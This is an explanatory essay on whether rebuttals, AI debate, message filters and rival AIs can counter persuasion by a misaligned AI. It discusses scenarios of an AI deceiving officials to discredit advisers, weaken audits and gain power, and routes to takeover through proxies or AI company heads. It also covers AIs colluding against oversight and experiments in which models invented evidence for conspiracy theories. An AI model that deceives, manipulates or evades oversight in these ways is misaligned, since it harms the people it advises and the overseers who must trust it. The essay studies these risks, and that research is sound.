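Besides offsetting biases, the proof requires that the outcome be the same whichever adviser becomes helpful, which is true if a helpful adviser could teach the user the best action. The advisers must also commit to their behaviour in advance, as a company does when it releases a model, and the user must know that behaviour and respond to it optimally. In another version of the result, the user instead tests each adviser and then relies only on the best one. In both versions, an AI that behaves well during testing and deceives its user later would violate the assumptions.

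The condition also fails if every adviser leans the same way. If all the available AI systems were biased toward weakening oversight, no weighted average of their goals would match those of an official who did not share that bias. Collina and colleagues suggest that training errors might cancel out across many models, which requires the errors to be reasonably independent.

With many users, the result depends on whether providers can personalise their models. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a similar guarantee for every user in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, if providers can tailor a model to each one. When each provider must offer everyone the same model, there can be equilibria in which the models reveal almost nothing useful, because a provider may withhold facts from everybody to avoid informing a few. People who discuss manipulation usually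 worry about personalisation, but here it lets providers compete for each user separately.

### AI debate

These economic models limit dishonesty by assuming that persuaders cannot forge evidence or that users know how their advisers behave. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) instead let persuaders say anything and rely on an opponent to expose lies.

Irving and colleagues propose debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to find flaws in what the other said. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

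One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a weak judge could catch a much stronger liar. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose a dishonest agent says there are 170. The honest agent asks for separate counts for 1 to 500 and 501 to 1,000. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if the dishonest agent's counts add up to 170, at least one of them must be wrong. The honest agent points to a wrong half, and the dishonest agent must split that half again. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

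The general version of this argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone, and can answer more if one AI supplies a solution that is easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in games of limited length. The honest side wins if it has an opening statement that leaves it an answer to every possible reply, and so on until the judge can see who is right. The judge hears only one line of argument, which the debaters have chosen from all the possible ones.

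Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy. Human judges make mistakes, and training may not produce perfect debaters. Debate also needs some evidence that nobody can fake. If one agent says a hidden coin landed heads and the other says tails, the judge can learn nothing from their arguments. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose judging a debate format by how accurate its most persuasive answer is. Even in their simple model, a debater may have reason to confuse the judge or stall.

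### Arguments too complex to refute

In the prime-counting debate, the honest agent always knows which half contains the error. The main theoretical objection to AI debate is that a dishonest agent could build an argument whose error nobody can find. Suppose a misaligned AI presents a thousand-step argument that removing some safeguard is safe. Its opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but each step looks plausible. If exactly one step is wrong and the opponent can only guess which one the judge should inspect, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right.

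Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions, and called such cases obfuscated arguments. Cross-examining the dishonest side may not help, because it may not know where the error is either. Judges cannot simply reject long arguments, since some true conclusions need them, and they cannot accept every argument that goes unrefuted. The original proposal allowed a judge to treat one side's failure to refute an argument as reliable evidence for it, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes, but when the argument is obfuscated, that failure is not reliable evidence.

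One reply is to change the rules of debate so that the honest side needs less computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the honest side in the original theory might need an exponential number of computational steps. In their new protocols it needs only a polynomial number, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, a polynomial such as *n*² gives 2,500 steps, while the exponential 2ⁿ gives more than a thousand trillion.

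This reply works when the honest side can reach the answer by a manageable procedure that the judge can check in pieces. It helps less when an expert recognises a false conclusion from experience but cannot break that judgement into steps. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed another protocol for obfuscated arguments. One AI divides its case into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each, so the second AI can express doubt without locating the exact error. The honest side then needs only about as much computation as its opponent, provided the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

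The objection therefore no longer rules out debate in principle, but nobody has shown that the arguments used in politics or AI development meet these conditions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute and collaborators, sets out what else a developer would need to show before relying on debate to stop an AI from sabotaging research. The AI must have become good at debate, being good at debate must mean being mostly honest, the AI must stay honest once in use, and the setting must be able to tolerate some errors. The last requirement is hard to meet when an official has to decide once whether to give an AI access to a critical system.

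### Screening messages and improving judgement

Outside a debate, a capable opponent may not get a chance to respond. One proposal is to have a defender examine messages before people read them. Christiano defended this idea in an online exchange with the researcher Wei Dai. They were discussing a story by Christiano in which AI alignment fails but people are still mostly protected from AI persuasion.

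In the world Christiano imagines, people ignore messages from strangers, and automated systems read most other messages first. These systems block a message or warn the recipient about its intended effect. Senders might also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so they would be penalised for a failed attack. He argues that recognising manipulation takes about as much sophistication as producing it. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead someone, an equally capable defender can predict the same effect.

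Dai asked how people could avoid hostile content without retreating into an information bubble of trusted people and AIs. He also doubted that a filter could tell an ordinary conversation about ethics from one that an AI had optimised to convert the listener. A filter might flag anything a person would not normally say, but people do change their minds. Dai worried that people would hesitate to share a new opinion in case other people's filters flagged it as a sign of manipulation, and that moral progress would depend on which opinions the filters counted as normal.

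Christiano replied that a filter should look at what a message does to its reader, whoever sent it. He conceded that one persuasive message might look innocent, because the defender cannot see the alternatives the attacker rejected. After several messages, though, the defender should notice that the errors all push in the same direction. This is a good answer for factual claims that the defender can check, but a weaker one for Dai's philosophical example, where the recipient and the filter may both be unable to recognise the error. Christiano thought it best to put off such questions until the dangerous period of AI development had passed. He also said the whole problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it did not seem particularly hard in principle.

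Forethought, a research organisation, has a broader programme of using AI to improve people's judgement. Its *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, sets a goal of "asymmetric persuasion", in which AI is much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. An early test suggested that the models of the time were already somewhat better at persuading people of true things. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes by people who don't want a takeover, and says his own estimate of the risk would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the danger.

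His proposals include independent evaluators who measure how truthful AI systems are. An evaluator could, for example, test whether people answer questions about a topic less accurately after discussing it with an AI, which would reveal misleading advice even if every sentence in it were true. He also proposes laws against AI systems systematically telling different audiences contradictory things, and wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at similar times so that they can check one another.

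Better tools could also weaken the advantage that accurate defenders now have. A later Forethought article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, observes that good misinformation tracking currently depends on editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. As AI takes over the development work, computing power will matter more, and attackers can buy that too. Forethought also worries that people will trust a poor or biased tool early on, and that the tool will keep recommending itself. It therefore favours open systems that outsiders can audit.

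### The conditions for truth to win

These theories make different assumptions, but the case for accurate defenders depends on three conditions: people can check the claims, the persuaders have opposing interests, and the decision-maker hears both sides.

Checking matters because adding more advisers cannot fully replace it. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) studies cheap talk, in which anyone can say anything without penalty, and finds that the audience cannot fully learn the truth however many advisers there are. An audience can easily check an AI's claim about a published budget, but the AI's account of a private conversation may be as hard to check as the hidden coin.

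Opposition between two parties helps only if they are opposed on the claim in question. Two companies that compete fiercely for customers may both want regulators to believe that their products need little testing. AI systems that are supposed to check each other might also collude, and a proof that covers only cases where one adviser changes its behaviour by itself does not rule this out.

The decision-maker must hear both sides before acting, and it helps if the two sides can hear each other. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways of consulting people who can misreport facts but lose something by doing so. Consulting people with opposed interests publicly and in turn is the only one that is efficient, resistant to collusion and as simple as possible.

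## The views that opposition would not be heard, or would do harm of its own

Both optimistic views assume that the people an attacker is trying to persuade will hear an opponent's rebuttal and take it seriously. They also assume that the contest itself leaves people no worse off. Some writers think a powerful AI would be so useful and widely trusted that its users would seldom hear a rebuttal, or would dismiss it. Others expect people to hear many rebuttals and to become worse at telling good arguments from bad ones as a result.

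### An adviser that is almost always right

The fullest case that opposition would go unheard is *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that describes the politician and the longtime adviser. Its author has run tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress, and thinks most participants underestimate how persuasive the AIs in it would be. The post is about AIs at that level, which outperform people at every task a remote worker could do and speed up AI research a hundredfold. The author doubts that even these AIs could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but thinks they would only need to convince people of something surprising yet possible, such as the accusation against the adviser.

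The politician believes the AI largely because of its track record, and little because of clever argument. The AI had earlier raised concerns about an infrastructure bill. The politician dismissed them, the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spent hours helping to limit the political damage. The politician learned to listen when the AI pushed back. By the time the AI turns on the adviser, it has been right about so many surprising things that another surprising claim does not stand out.

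A politician in this position would be reasoning sensibly. If the AI makes 200 surprising claims in a year and 199 are true, anyone who believes them all will be right 99.5% of the time, which few human advisers could match. Spending two hours checking each claim would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to find a single lie. Checking a random tenth would take one week and have a nine in ten chance of missing the lie.

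Distrust is also a disadvantage when others are competing for the same job. A politician who stops to verify the AI's work moves more slowly than a rival who doesn't, so the author expects people who trust the AI to outcompete those who might have caught it.

This argument has a gap, because the lies that would help an AI take over are not a random sample of its claims. Many would concern who supervises it, what it can access, or whether to listen to someone who objects to it. If only five of the 200 claims are of that kind, checking all five takes ten hours. A rule requiring these checks should catch a false reason for cancelling an audit, but it is less likely to catch the accusation against the adviser, which looks like ordinary office politics. The author also thinks the damage could come from many decisions that are not individually catastrophic, and a rule broad enough to cover all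 of those would cover most of a politician's work.

### What happens to a rebuttal

The post lists eight influences on what people believe: a source's past record, the beliefs of people around them, authority, repetition, self-interest, identity, evidence, and their habit of seeking the truth. The author thinks an AI could exploit most of these, and that the habit of seeking the truth is the hardest to exploit. A rebuttal mainly changes the evidence, and doesn't change the AI's record of good advice or the influence of colleagues who hold the same false belief because they use the same AI.

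A rebuttal may also never reach the politician. The politician's AI decides which documents come first and summarises many of them, so it can leave out a counterargument or describe it uncharitably. Even if someone gets past the AI, such as an employee who is losing a job because of the lie and walks into the politician's office, the author expects the politician to treat this as one argument against many and carry on.

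The author cites a precedent in the tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe. They are a poor match for the politician, who never hears the truth. The executives had money at stake and refused to admit the truth, and their companies' own documents later showed how much they knew. The public did eventually accept that smoking kills, although it took decades.

A reader's comment gives a better example. British police supported a ban on an Israeli football club's fans, and their evidence included an earlier visit by the team to the UK that an AI had made up. Outsiders exposed the error and the police chief left the job, but by then the match had been played without those fans.

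A second AI might succeed where human critics fail, since the politician may trust it as much as the first. The author sees this as a possible reason for hope, but thinks it requires the second AI to be both willing and able to expose the first. AIs with different goals might still collude, and even a willing AI can only expose work it sees. A politician who saw two trusted AIs contradict each other might realise that one was lying. But the author thinks it is also plausible that the politician would dismiss the disagreement as the sort of mistake AIs sometimes make, or start to favour one of them. A politician who lost confidence in both would fall behind colleagues who had not.

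The author also suggests several precautions. Governments could have AIs with conflicting goals check each other's work. They could make it harder for copies of one AI to coordinate by not giving them a large memory shared across departments. An official who caught an AI lying could report it to the developer, which might find it easier to retrain the model than to change the minds of everyone it had misled.

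The author thinks none of these measures clearly solves the problem and fears that fast progress would leave little time to adopt them. But two of them are largely decisions about which AI systems to buy and how to set them up. A government could make those decisions long before anyone built an AI as capable as the one in the story.

### Are AI advisers like human ones?

The most substantial reply in the comments is that governments already cope with unreliable experts. Human technical advisers overstate threats from their own field and have political biases, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause problems of roughly the same size, unless events become so strange that decision-makers cannot follow them even with help from advisers who argue against each other. The commenter also expects developers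 to control what their models say on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned, and asks what catastrophic belief an AI could persuade people to adopt that human advisers could not.

The author answers that AI would weaken two checks on human advisers. One adviser had difficulty influencing many decision-makers, and decision-makers themselves did nearly all the important thinking about whom to believe. A powerful AI would be both executive assistant and expert adviser, so it would summarise the documents and conversations that a politician might use to check its advice. It could do the same for many other people in government.

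The point about reaching many decision-makers is the stronger of the two. If ten ministers each have their own adviser, and each adviser independently has a one-in-ten chance of misleading the minister on some question, the chance that at least six do so at once is about one in 7,000. If all ten ministers instead rely on one AI that is as trustworthy as each adviser, the chance that it misleads them all is one in ten. With separate advisers, some ministers will also usually have heard the truth and can tell the rest. The number of independent AI systems in a government could therefore matter more than how persuasive any one of them is.

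On the commenter's last question, the author has no particular catastrophic belief in mind beyond examples such as distrust of a key adviser. This makes the argument hard to test, because a critic cannot check whether existing safeguards would stop an unspecified lie.

The two partly agree in the end. They had been imagining different AIs, and the commenter accepts that people would be strongly tempted to defer to the more capable ones on every question of strategy. The commenter still thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for this, since the influence would come from the AI's competence.

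The choice between "persuasion" and "deference" affects which defence makes sense. Better rebuttals are a defence against persuasion, but it would help more against deference to make sure that people still have the time and knowledge to reach important decisions without the AI. Deference also builds up over months of good advice, so experiments in which volunteers spend a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot provide little evidence about it.

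### Power as an efficient market

Misleading one politician is far from controlling a country. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, grew out of an argument about whether AI persuasion could get from one to the other. The author's friend thought it could not, because there is mostly "an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, prices already reflect what people know, so nobody can reliably find a bargain. Similarly, the friend's argument goes, so many people want power that any easy route to it already has competitors on it. Unlike a computer, which can be hacked from one minute to the next, a society pushes back, because people notice new tricks and adapt to them.

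The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took power despite opposition. If humans could do it, an AI more intelligent than any human could help a human proxy do it, or could back many proxies and concentrate on those who made progress.

One objection is that even dictators are constrained by the people around them. But Stalin had enough power to build an atomic bomb, and the author thinks an AI with that much power could order people to build the infrastructure it needed to do without them. Another objection is that dictators were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening. The author thinks an AI could also wait for an opening, such as the unemployment AI might cause. Dictators also tend to have an unusually explicit desire for power, which would be a strange coincidence if their success were pure luck.

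These examples show that society's resistance sometimes fails, but not how often. The author accepts that most people with such ambitions get nowhere, which is why the argument relies on backing many proxies. Whether that works depends on what happens when opponents catch one of them. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of winning power and a 5% chance of exposing the AI behind it. If exposure ends the whole campaign, the AI succeeds only one time in six, however many proxies it is willing to back. If the AI loses only the exposed proxy, a hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of success, and it can keep trying after that.

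Hitler's rise is some evidence for the more worrying assumption. He led a failed coup in 1923, went to prison for it, and became chancellor ten years later, when everyone knew what he wanted. But he had a mass movement behind him, and conservative politicians who thought they could control him. It should be easier to build a coalition against an AI caught plotting a coup than against a popular politician, as long as nobody powerful still wanted to keep the AI running. The three dictators also used armed force and took advantage of states in crisis, so their careers are weak evidence of what persuasion can do alone.

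The author's better argument is that an AI might need to persuade very few people. It could start with the heads of AI companies, who expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone else, think well of what they helped to make. If it controlled a leading AI company, it could put spyware into the code that the company's models write for customers and reach almost a billion people through the company's chat windows. The author cites "AI psychosis", in which people become deluded through involvement with a chatbot and some ruin their lives, as evidence that people are vulnerable.

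Such cases suggest that chatbots can have extreme effects on some people. But the author concedes that these people are probably more mentally ill than average, and nobody selected them in advance. If one user in 10,000 is that susceptible, a chatbot with a billion users has 100,000 such users, but the chance that a particular chief executive is among them may be no higher than one in 10,000. The author offers only personal impressions of executives' characters to support the claim that they are easier targets than most. An executive also has a board, colleagues and competitors, any of whom might notice a sudden change of policy.

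One reader doubted that AI would soon be superhuman at persuasion. People have depended on persuading one another for most of their history, so evolution has probably made them much better at it than at mathematics, leaving less room for an AI to improve on them. Another asked what an AI would do with power while it still needed humans to run the economy. The proposed answer was that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved alignment, speed up the deployment of robots, and take over once it no longer needed anyone. This partly supports the efficient-market side, because the AI would have to sustain a false technical claim until the robots were deployed, while researchers and rival companies had good reason to test it.

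AI could also increase or reduce competition for power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes researchers who think highly persuasive AI could consolidate influence among people who already have it, but could instead help public defenders, small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents if it became cheap and widely available. Among readers of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one hoped that many more people would compete and power would spread out, while another feared that the few owners of very expensive computing equipment would end up with nearly all of it.

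The efficient-market argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could win national power in an open contest. Like the argument from election campaigns, it is much less reassuring about quiet influence over a few people.

### How an even contest could harm judgement

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo worried about a world with many persuaders rather than one. The essay begins with a remark by Wei Dai, who expected that people would one day be able to ask an AI for the arguments most likely to convince any audience of any conclusion. Dai thought nobody could then join a discussion without risking their values. Another forum user, Benquo, wondered whether most people already live in such a world. If so, taking arguments at face value would be "a security vulnerability" for them. They would dismiss sophisticated arguments and judge whether the speaker seemed friendly by signs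 of group membership that are hard to fake.

Following one's political or social group instead of judging arguments would be a reasonable response to excellent persuaders. An argument is informative only if true claims attract convincing arguments more often than false ones do. Suppose people can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An undecided listener who hears a convincing argument should then be 80% confident in the claim. If everyone gets an AI that can produce a convincing argument for 95% of claims, whether true or false, the same listener should stay at 50%, because the argument would probably have sounded just as good if the claim were false. If the listener's group is right 60% of the time, following the group is now the better policy.

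This can happen even if neither side gains. A survey might show no net change in average opinion, even though people who used to be right 80% of the time after hearing a convincing argument were now right 60% of the time.

Some resistance to argument is healthy. The forum user leogao, in *leogao's shortform*, recalls preparing so many replies in defense of a position that other people could not easily find holes in it. They remained unconvinced, which baffled leogao, and they turned out to be right. leogao suspects that with enough preparation someone could defend almost any false belief this well. A listener who spent long enough with believers in a flat Earth might be unable to refute them and have to fall back on rules of thumb. Asking whether independent experts agree is a fairly good one, and better than group loyalty, which also protects the group's own mistakes.

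Kokotajlo expected ideological groups to use AI both to win converts and to strengthen the faith of existing members. The tools would include chatbots, systems that coach a human persuader during a conversation, and the recommendation algorithms that choose what people read. A commenter pointed out that people who research a topic through a biased search engine will feel more certain of their conclusion because they seem to have reached it on their own. Kokotajlo thought many people would use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs.

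Kokotajlo originally expected the harm to come from inequality. If every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change, but larger ideologies would have more money and data, so a few would dominate. A reader objected that the harm did not depend on this. The number of ideologies could stay the same while each became "stickier" (harder to leave). People would then lose the sources that several sides trust and find it harder to cooperate in a crisis, much as distrust of public health advice made vaccination harder during the Covid pandemic. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number of ideologies. With that change, his argument applies even when rival persuaders are equally powerful.

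Another commenter thought competition would still provide some protection. Persuaders who wanted humanity to devote itself to making paperclips, a standard example of a pointless AI goal, would be at a great disadvantage against those promoting more attractive values. Kokotajlo agreed with this too. But a misaligned AI does not need people to share its goals if it can get what it wants by making them believe something false about an audit or a colleague.

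### Whether this harm would make takeover more likely

Kokotajlo worried mainly that a society with worse judgement would be worse at noticing and solving problems, including the dangers of AI. A misaligned AI could then benefit without persuading anybody, because people would ignore a researcher's sound warning along with other clever arguments.

However, people who ignore arguments would also ignore the attacker's, so the effect on takeover risk depends on which side needs to change minds. An official who distrusts every argument is a good safeguard if an AI must persuade them to grant it access to a critical system, but a danger if the AI already has access and a researcher is trying to get it withdrawn. The risk is therefore greatest once people depend on an AI, especially if they trust their own assistant but distrust everyone else.

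Kokotajlo thought persuasion tools would improve gradually, defences would improve too, and the result would be "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". By collective epistemology he meant how well a society works out what is true. He saw about a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment.

His evidence that better communication tools can damage judgement was fairly weak. He thought public reasoning had deteriorated over the previous decade or so, despite search engines and Wikipedia, and he noted suggestions that the printing press contributed to Europe's religious wars and radio to totalitarianism. A later reviewer of the essay pointed out that he had not explained why he thought the internet had made things worse, and suspected that the past looks better than it was because its worst material has not survived. A commenter argued that people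 misused writing and radio at first, but used them more truthfully as more people gained access.

Kokotajlo answered that competition of ideas does favour truth in science, business and sports betting, but apparently not in religion or politics. One likely reason is that bettors soon lose money when they are wrong, while voters may never find out. Claims about whether an AI is safe could fall into either group, depending on whether anyone can test them before it matters.

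Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that chatbots can now shift opinions substantially, but they do not test whether exposure to many such persuaders makes people worse at judging arguments. Researchers could test this by having one group spend several weeks hearing capable AIs argue both sides of various issues, while a control group had conversations on neutral subjects. Participants in both groups would then read either a sound argument or an equally fluent but unsound one on a new question, and the researchers would randomly attribute some of the arguments to the reader's own party.

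| What the weeks of AI argument did to people | Effect of a sound argument | Effect of an unsound argument | Extra effect of the party label |
|---|---|---|---|
| They judge arguments better | Same or larger | Smaller | Same or smaller |
| They distrust all arguments | Smaller | Smaller | Same |
| They judge by group loyalty | Smaller | Smaller | Larger |

Benquo's suggestion predicts the outcome in the last row. The closest existing evidence is mildly against it. Chong and Druckman found that when frames competed, their quality still mattered more than repetition. But their participants saw only a handful of frames written by people, and a "strong" frame in that research is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is accurate.

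Outside the laboratory, the theory predicts that beliefs about easily checked facts, such as whether unemployment has risen, would divide more sharply by party where people encounter more AI persuasion. It also predicts that trust in accurate sources would fall about as much as trust in inaccurate ones. Simply comparing places would not be enough to show this, because campaigns choose where to use AI and may favour places that are already polarised. Researchers would need a case where access to AI differed for reasons unrelated to politics, such as a chatbot released in some regions months before others.

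## Whether answering an AI's claims undoes their effect

The formula for net effect subtracts the defender's effect from the attacker's, but a false belief might be harder or easier to remove than to create. Researchers have tested this with AI as both attacker and defender. Correction mostly worked, and in one case it worked better than the formula predicts. However, the correctors had advantages that a defender against a misaligned AI might lack.

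### A false case and its correction

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a written conversation with an AI that argued for or against the theory. The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was allowed to invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance.

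For ethical reasons, the researchers then corrected everyone who had heard the case for the theory. These participants read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a new copy of the model, which was given the whole earlier conversation and rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points.

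| What participants heard in the first study | Final belief compared with the start |
|---|---|
| An AI arguing for the theory | +13.6 |
| An AI arguing for the theory, then the correction | −5.8 |
| An AI arguing against the theory | −12.1 |

In the second study, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, one participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after the AI supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

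If the two effects simply added up, people who heard both sides would finish 1.5 points above their starting belief (13.6 − 12.1). They finished 5.8 points below it, so the correction removed more than the false case had added. But they still believed the theory about six points more than people who had only heard the case against it, and in the second study this gap was almost ten points. The attacker therefore gained something by speaking, despite the correction. Part of the gap may have arisen because the corrector's task was to rebut particular claims instead of making the best case against the theory.

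The notice may account for much of the correction. It came from the people who had arranged the deception, so participants had little reason to doubt it, and no group received the rebuttal without it. A misaligned AI would presumably deny having lied. The corrector also knew every claim it had to answer and could read the first AI's secret instructions to persuade. Someone trying to correct what an assistant told a minister in private might not know the claims or the instructions.

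The correction also came within minutes, and nothing followed it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four AI models debated moral and political questions before an AI judge, and the debater that spoke second had a significant advantage. Chong and Druckman found a similar advantage for the later message in people when days or weeks separated the two messages. Costello and colleagues did not test the opposite order, in which a dishonest AI replies to an honest one. Some of the truth's apparent advantage may therefore be due to the order of the messages.

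The participants were also an easy audience for a correction. They had passed several attention checks, the study required them to go through the correction, and they had no decision or reputation at stake. By contrast, a politician who has already dismissed an adviser over a false accusation has a reason to keep believing it.

GPT-4o did the correcting in all four studies. In the last, it reversed the effect of newer and more capable models. A correcting model may not need to be as capable as the persuading model if it knows exactly what that model said.

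### Whether the truth persuades better

The equal effects in the first two studies are evidence that people don't simply recognise a false case when they hear one. In the first study, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as slightly stronger than the arguments against it, at 4.1 against 3.8 on a five-point scale. Across all four studies combined, they rated the arguments against it as stronger. Neither result suggests that people can reliably tell which AI is lying from how good its arguments sound.

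The accurate case did produce more of the very large changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false case more often produced small shifts, as if it persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it. How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. Getting an official to approve something they strongly oppose may take a large shift, but a small one could be enough to make an undecided official delay an audit.

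In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as persuasive as before, at 11.0 points, while the effect of its arguments for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. One reason is that in 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of the ordinary model's.

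That remaining 64% is a problem for fact-checkers. Another AI system checked the restricted model's claims in support of conspiracy theories against the web and rated only 6% plainly false, down from 23%. The model misled people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The most accurate quarter of conversations with the ordinary model also raised belief, by 11.5 points. A corrector that looks for false statements in such a conversation will find few, and would have to explain what was missing.

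The instruction also works only on a model that follows it. A developer can use it to stop customers from misusing an obedient AI. A misaligned AI might ignore it, or follow its wording while still misleading people with true statements.

The fourth study replaced GPT-4o with four of the most advanced models at the time, kept their normal safeguards, and again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
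|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. The other three models complied, and the one that lied least was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is another sign that persuasion does not depend on how many falsehoods an AI tells.

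The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The accurate side had a clear advantage on this measure. After people heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After people heard the case for it, the share who would post in favour rose by less than nine points with any model, and none of these increases was clearly different from zero. The two kinds of conversation nevertheless changed private belief by similar amounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share when it might be false, perhaps because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation.

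Nobody in the experiment posted anything, but if the result holds outside it, misled people would do little to spread the falsehood, which is good news about mass opinion. The result is less reassuring about the few people who make important decisions, because an official who keeps a doubtful belief private gives colleagues no chance to contradict it.

### Rumours in the days after an attack

A correction can also come from someone uninvolved in the original claim, days after people first heard it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied such corrections in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within a week of the attempt on Trump, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard the claim that it was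 staged.

The researchers recruited 472 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the first event 3 to 11 days after it happened. For the second event, they recruited 1,042 such people 6 to 8 days afterwards. One group talked to an AI that tried to reduce their belief, a second read a list of the known facts, and a third talked to an AI about something unrelated. The AI lowered belief in participants' own theories by about seven points in both experiments, compared with the unrelated conversation. The list of facts lowered belief by only about one point.

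Nobody admitted to a deception in these experiments, and the AI had no transcript of what people had heard. Seven points is a useful effect under those conditions, but far less than the 19 points that followed an admission. Participants' conspiratorial beliefs averaged about 64 on the same 100-point scale, so the AI left most of their belief intact. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. In particular, people may hold on more firmly to a belief they formed for themselves than to one they just acquired from a chatbot.

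The AI had few facts to use after the assassination attempt on Trump, because the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. It presented less evidence and spent more time urging patience, asking open questions and pointing people towards credible sources than it does with old conspiracy theories. This lowered belief in conspiracies but didn't increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little. In conversations after Kirk's death, when more facts were available, trust in the official account rose by about five points.

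This suggests that a defender can weaken an accusation before anyone has established what happened. A defender might respond the same way to a misaligned AI's claim about a private conversation, by asking what evidence would support it and advising people to wait. However, this would also weaken a true accusation. If a researcher with only partial evidence warned that an AI was behaving deceptively, an AI that urged everyone to be patient would help the attacker.

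Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit carries over to later events. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, another gunman hid on Trump's property. Participants who had talked to the correcting AI were less likely to think the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan, though general belief in conspiracies was about three points lower.

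### Two AIs in front of one person

In all these experiments, participants heard one AI at a time. The most direct test of contested persuasion would have each person talk to two AIs with opposite instructions, and compare the change in opinion with the change each AI produces alone. No published experiment appears to have done this for political opinions. The closest experiments are on AI debate, and they measure how many people choose the right answer to a factual question.

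Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical views. Each judged whether several claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question either copy. In others, a single copy acted as adviser and argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the published version, which also covers claims about climate change, debate's advantage over a single adviser ranged from 4% to 10%.

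An unopposed adviser did more damage when it was wrong than these averages suggest. About half of the people who began with the right answer gave it up after a lone adviser argued against it. Among those who heard a debate instead, 12% to 20% gave it up, depending on how confident they had been. Opposition also weakened the honest side, but by less. A lone adviser with the right answer persuaded 75% of the people who had started out wrong, while a debate persuaded 33% to 62%.

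| What the participant heard | Share who ended with the right answer |
|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 84% |
| Two AIs arguing for opposite answers | 70% |
| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 37% |

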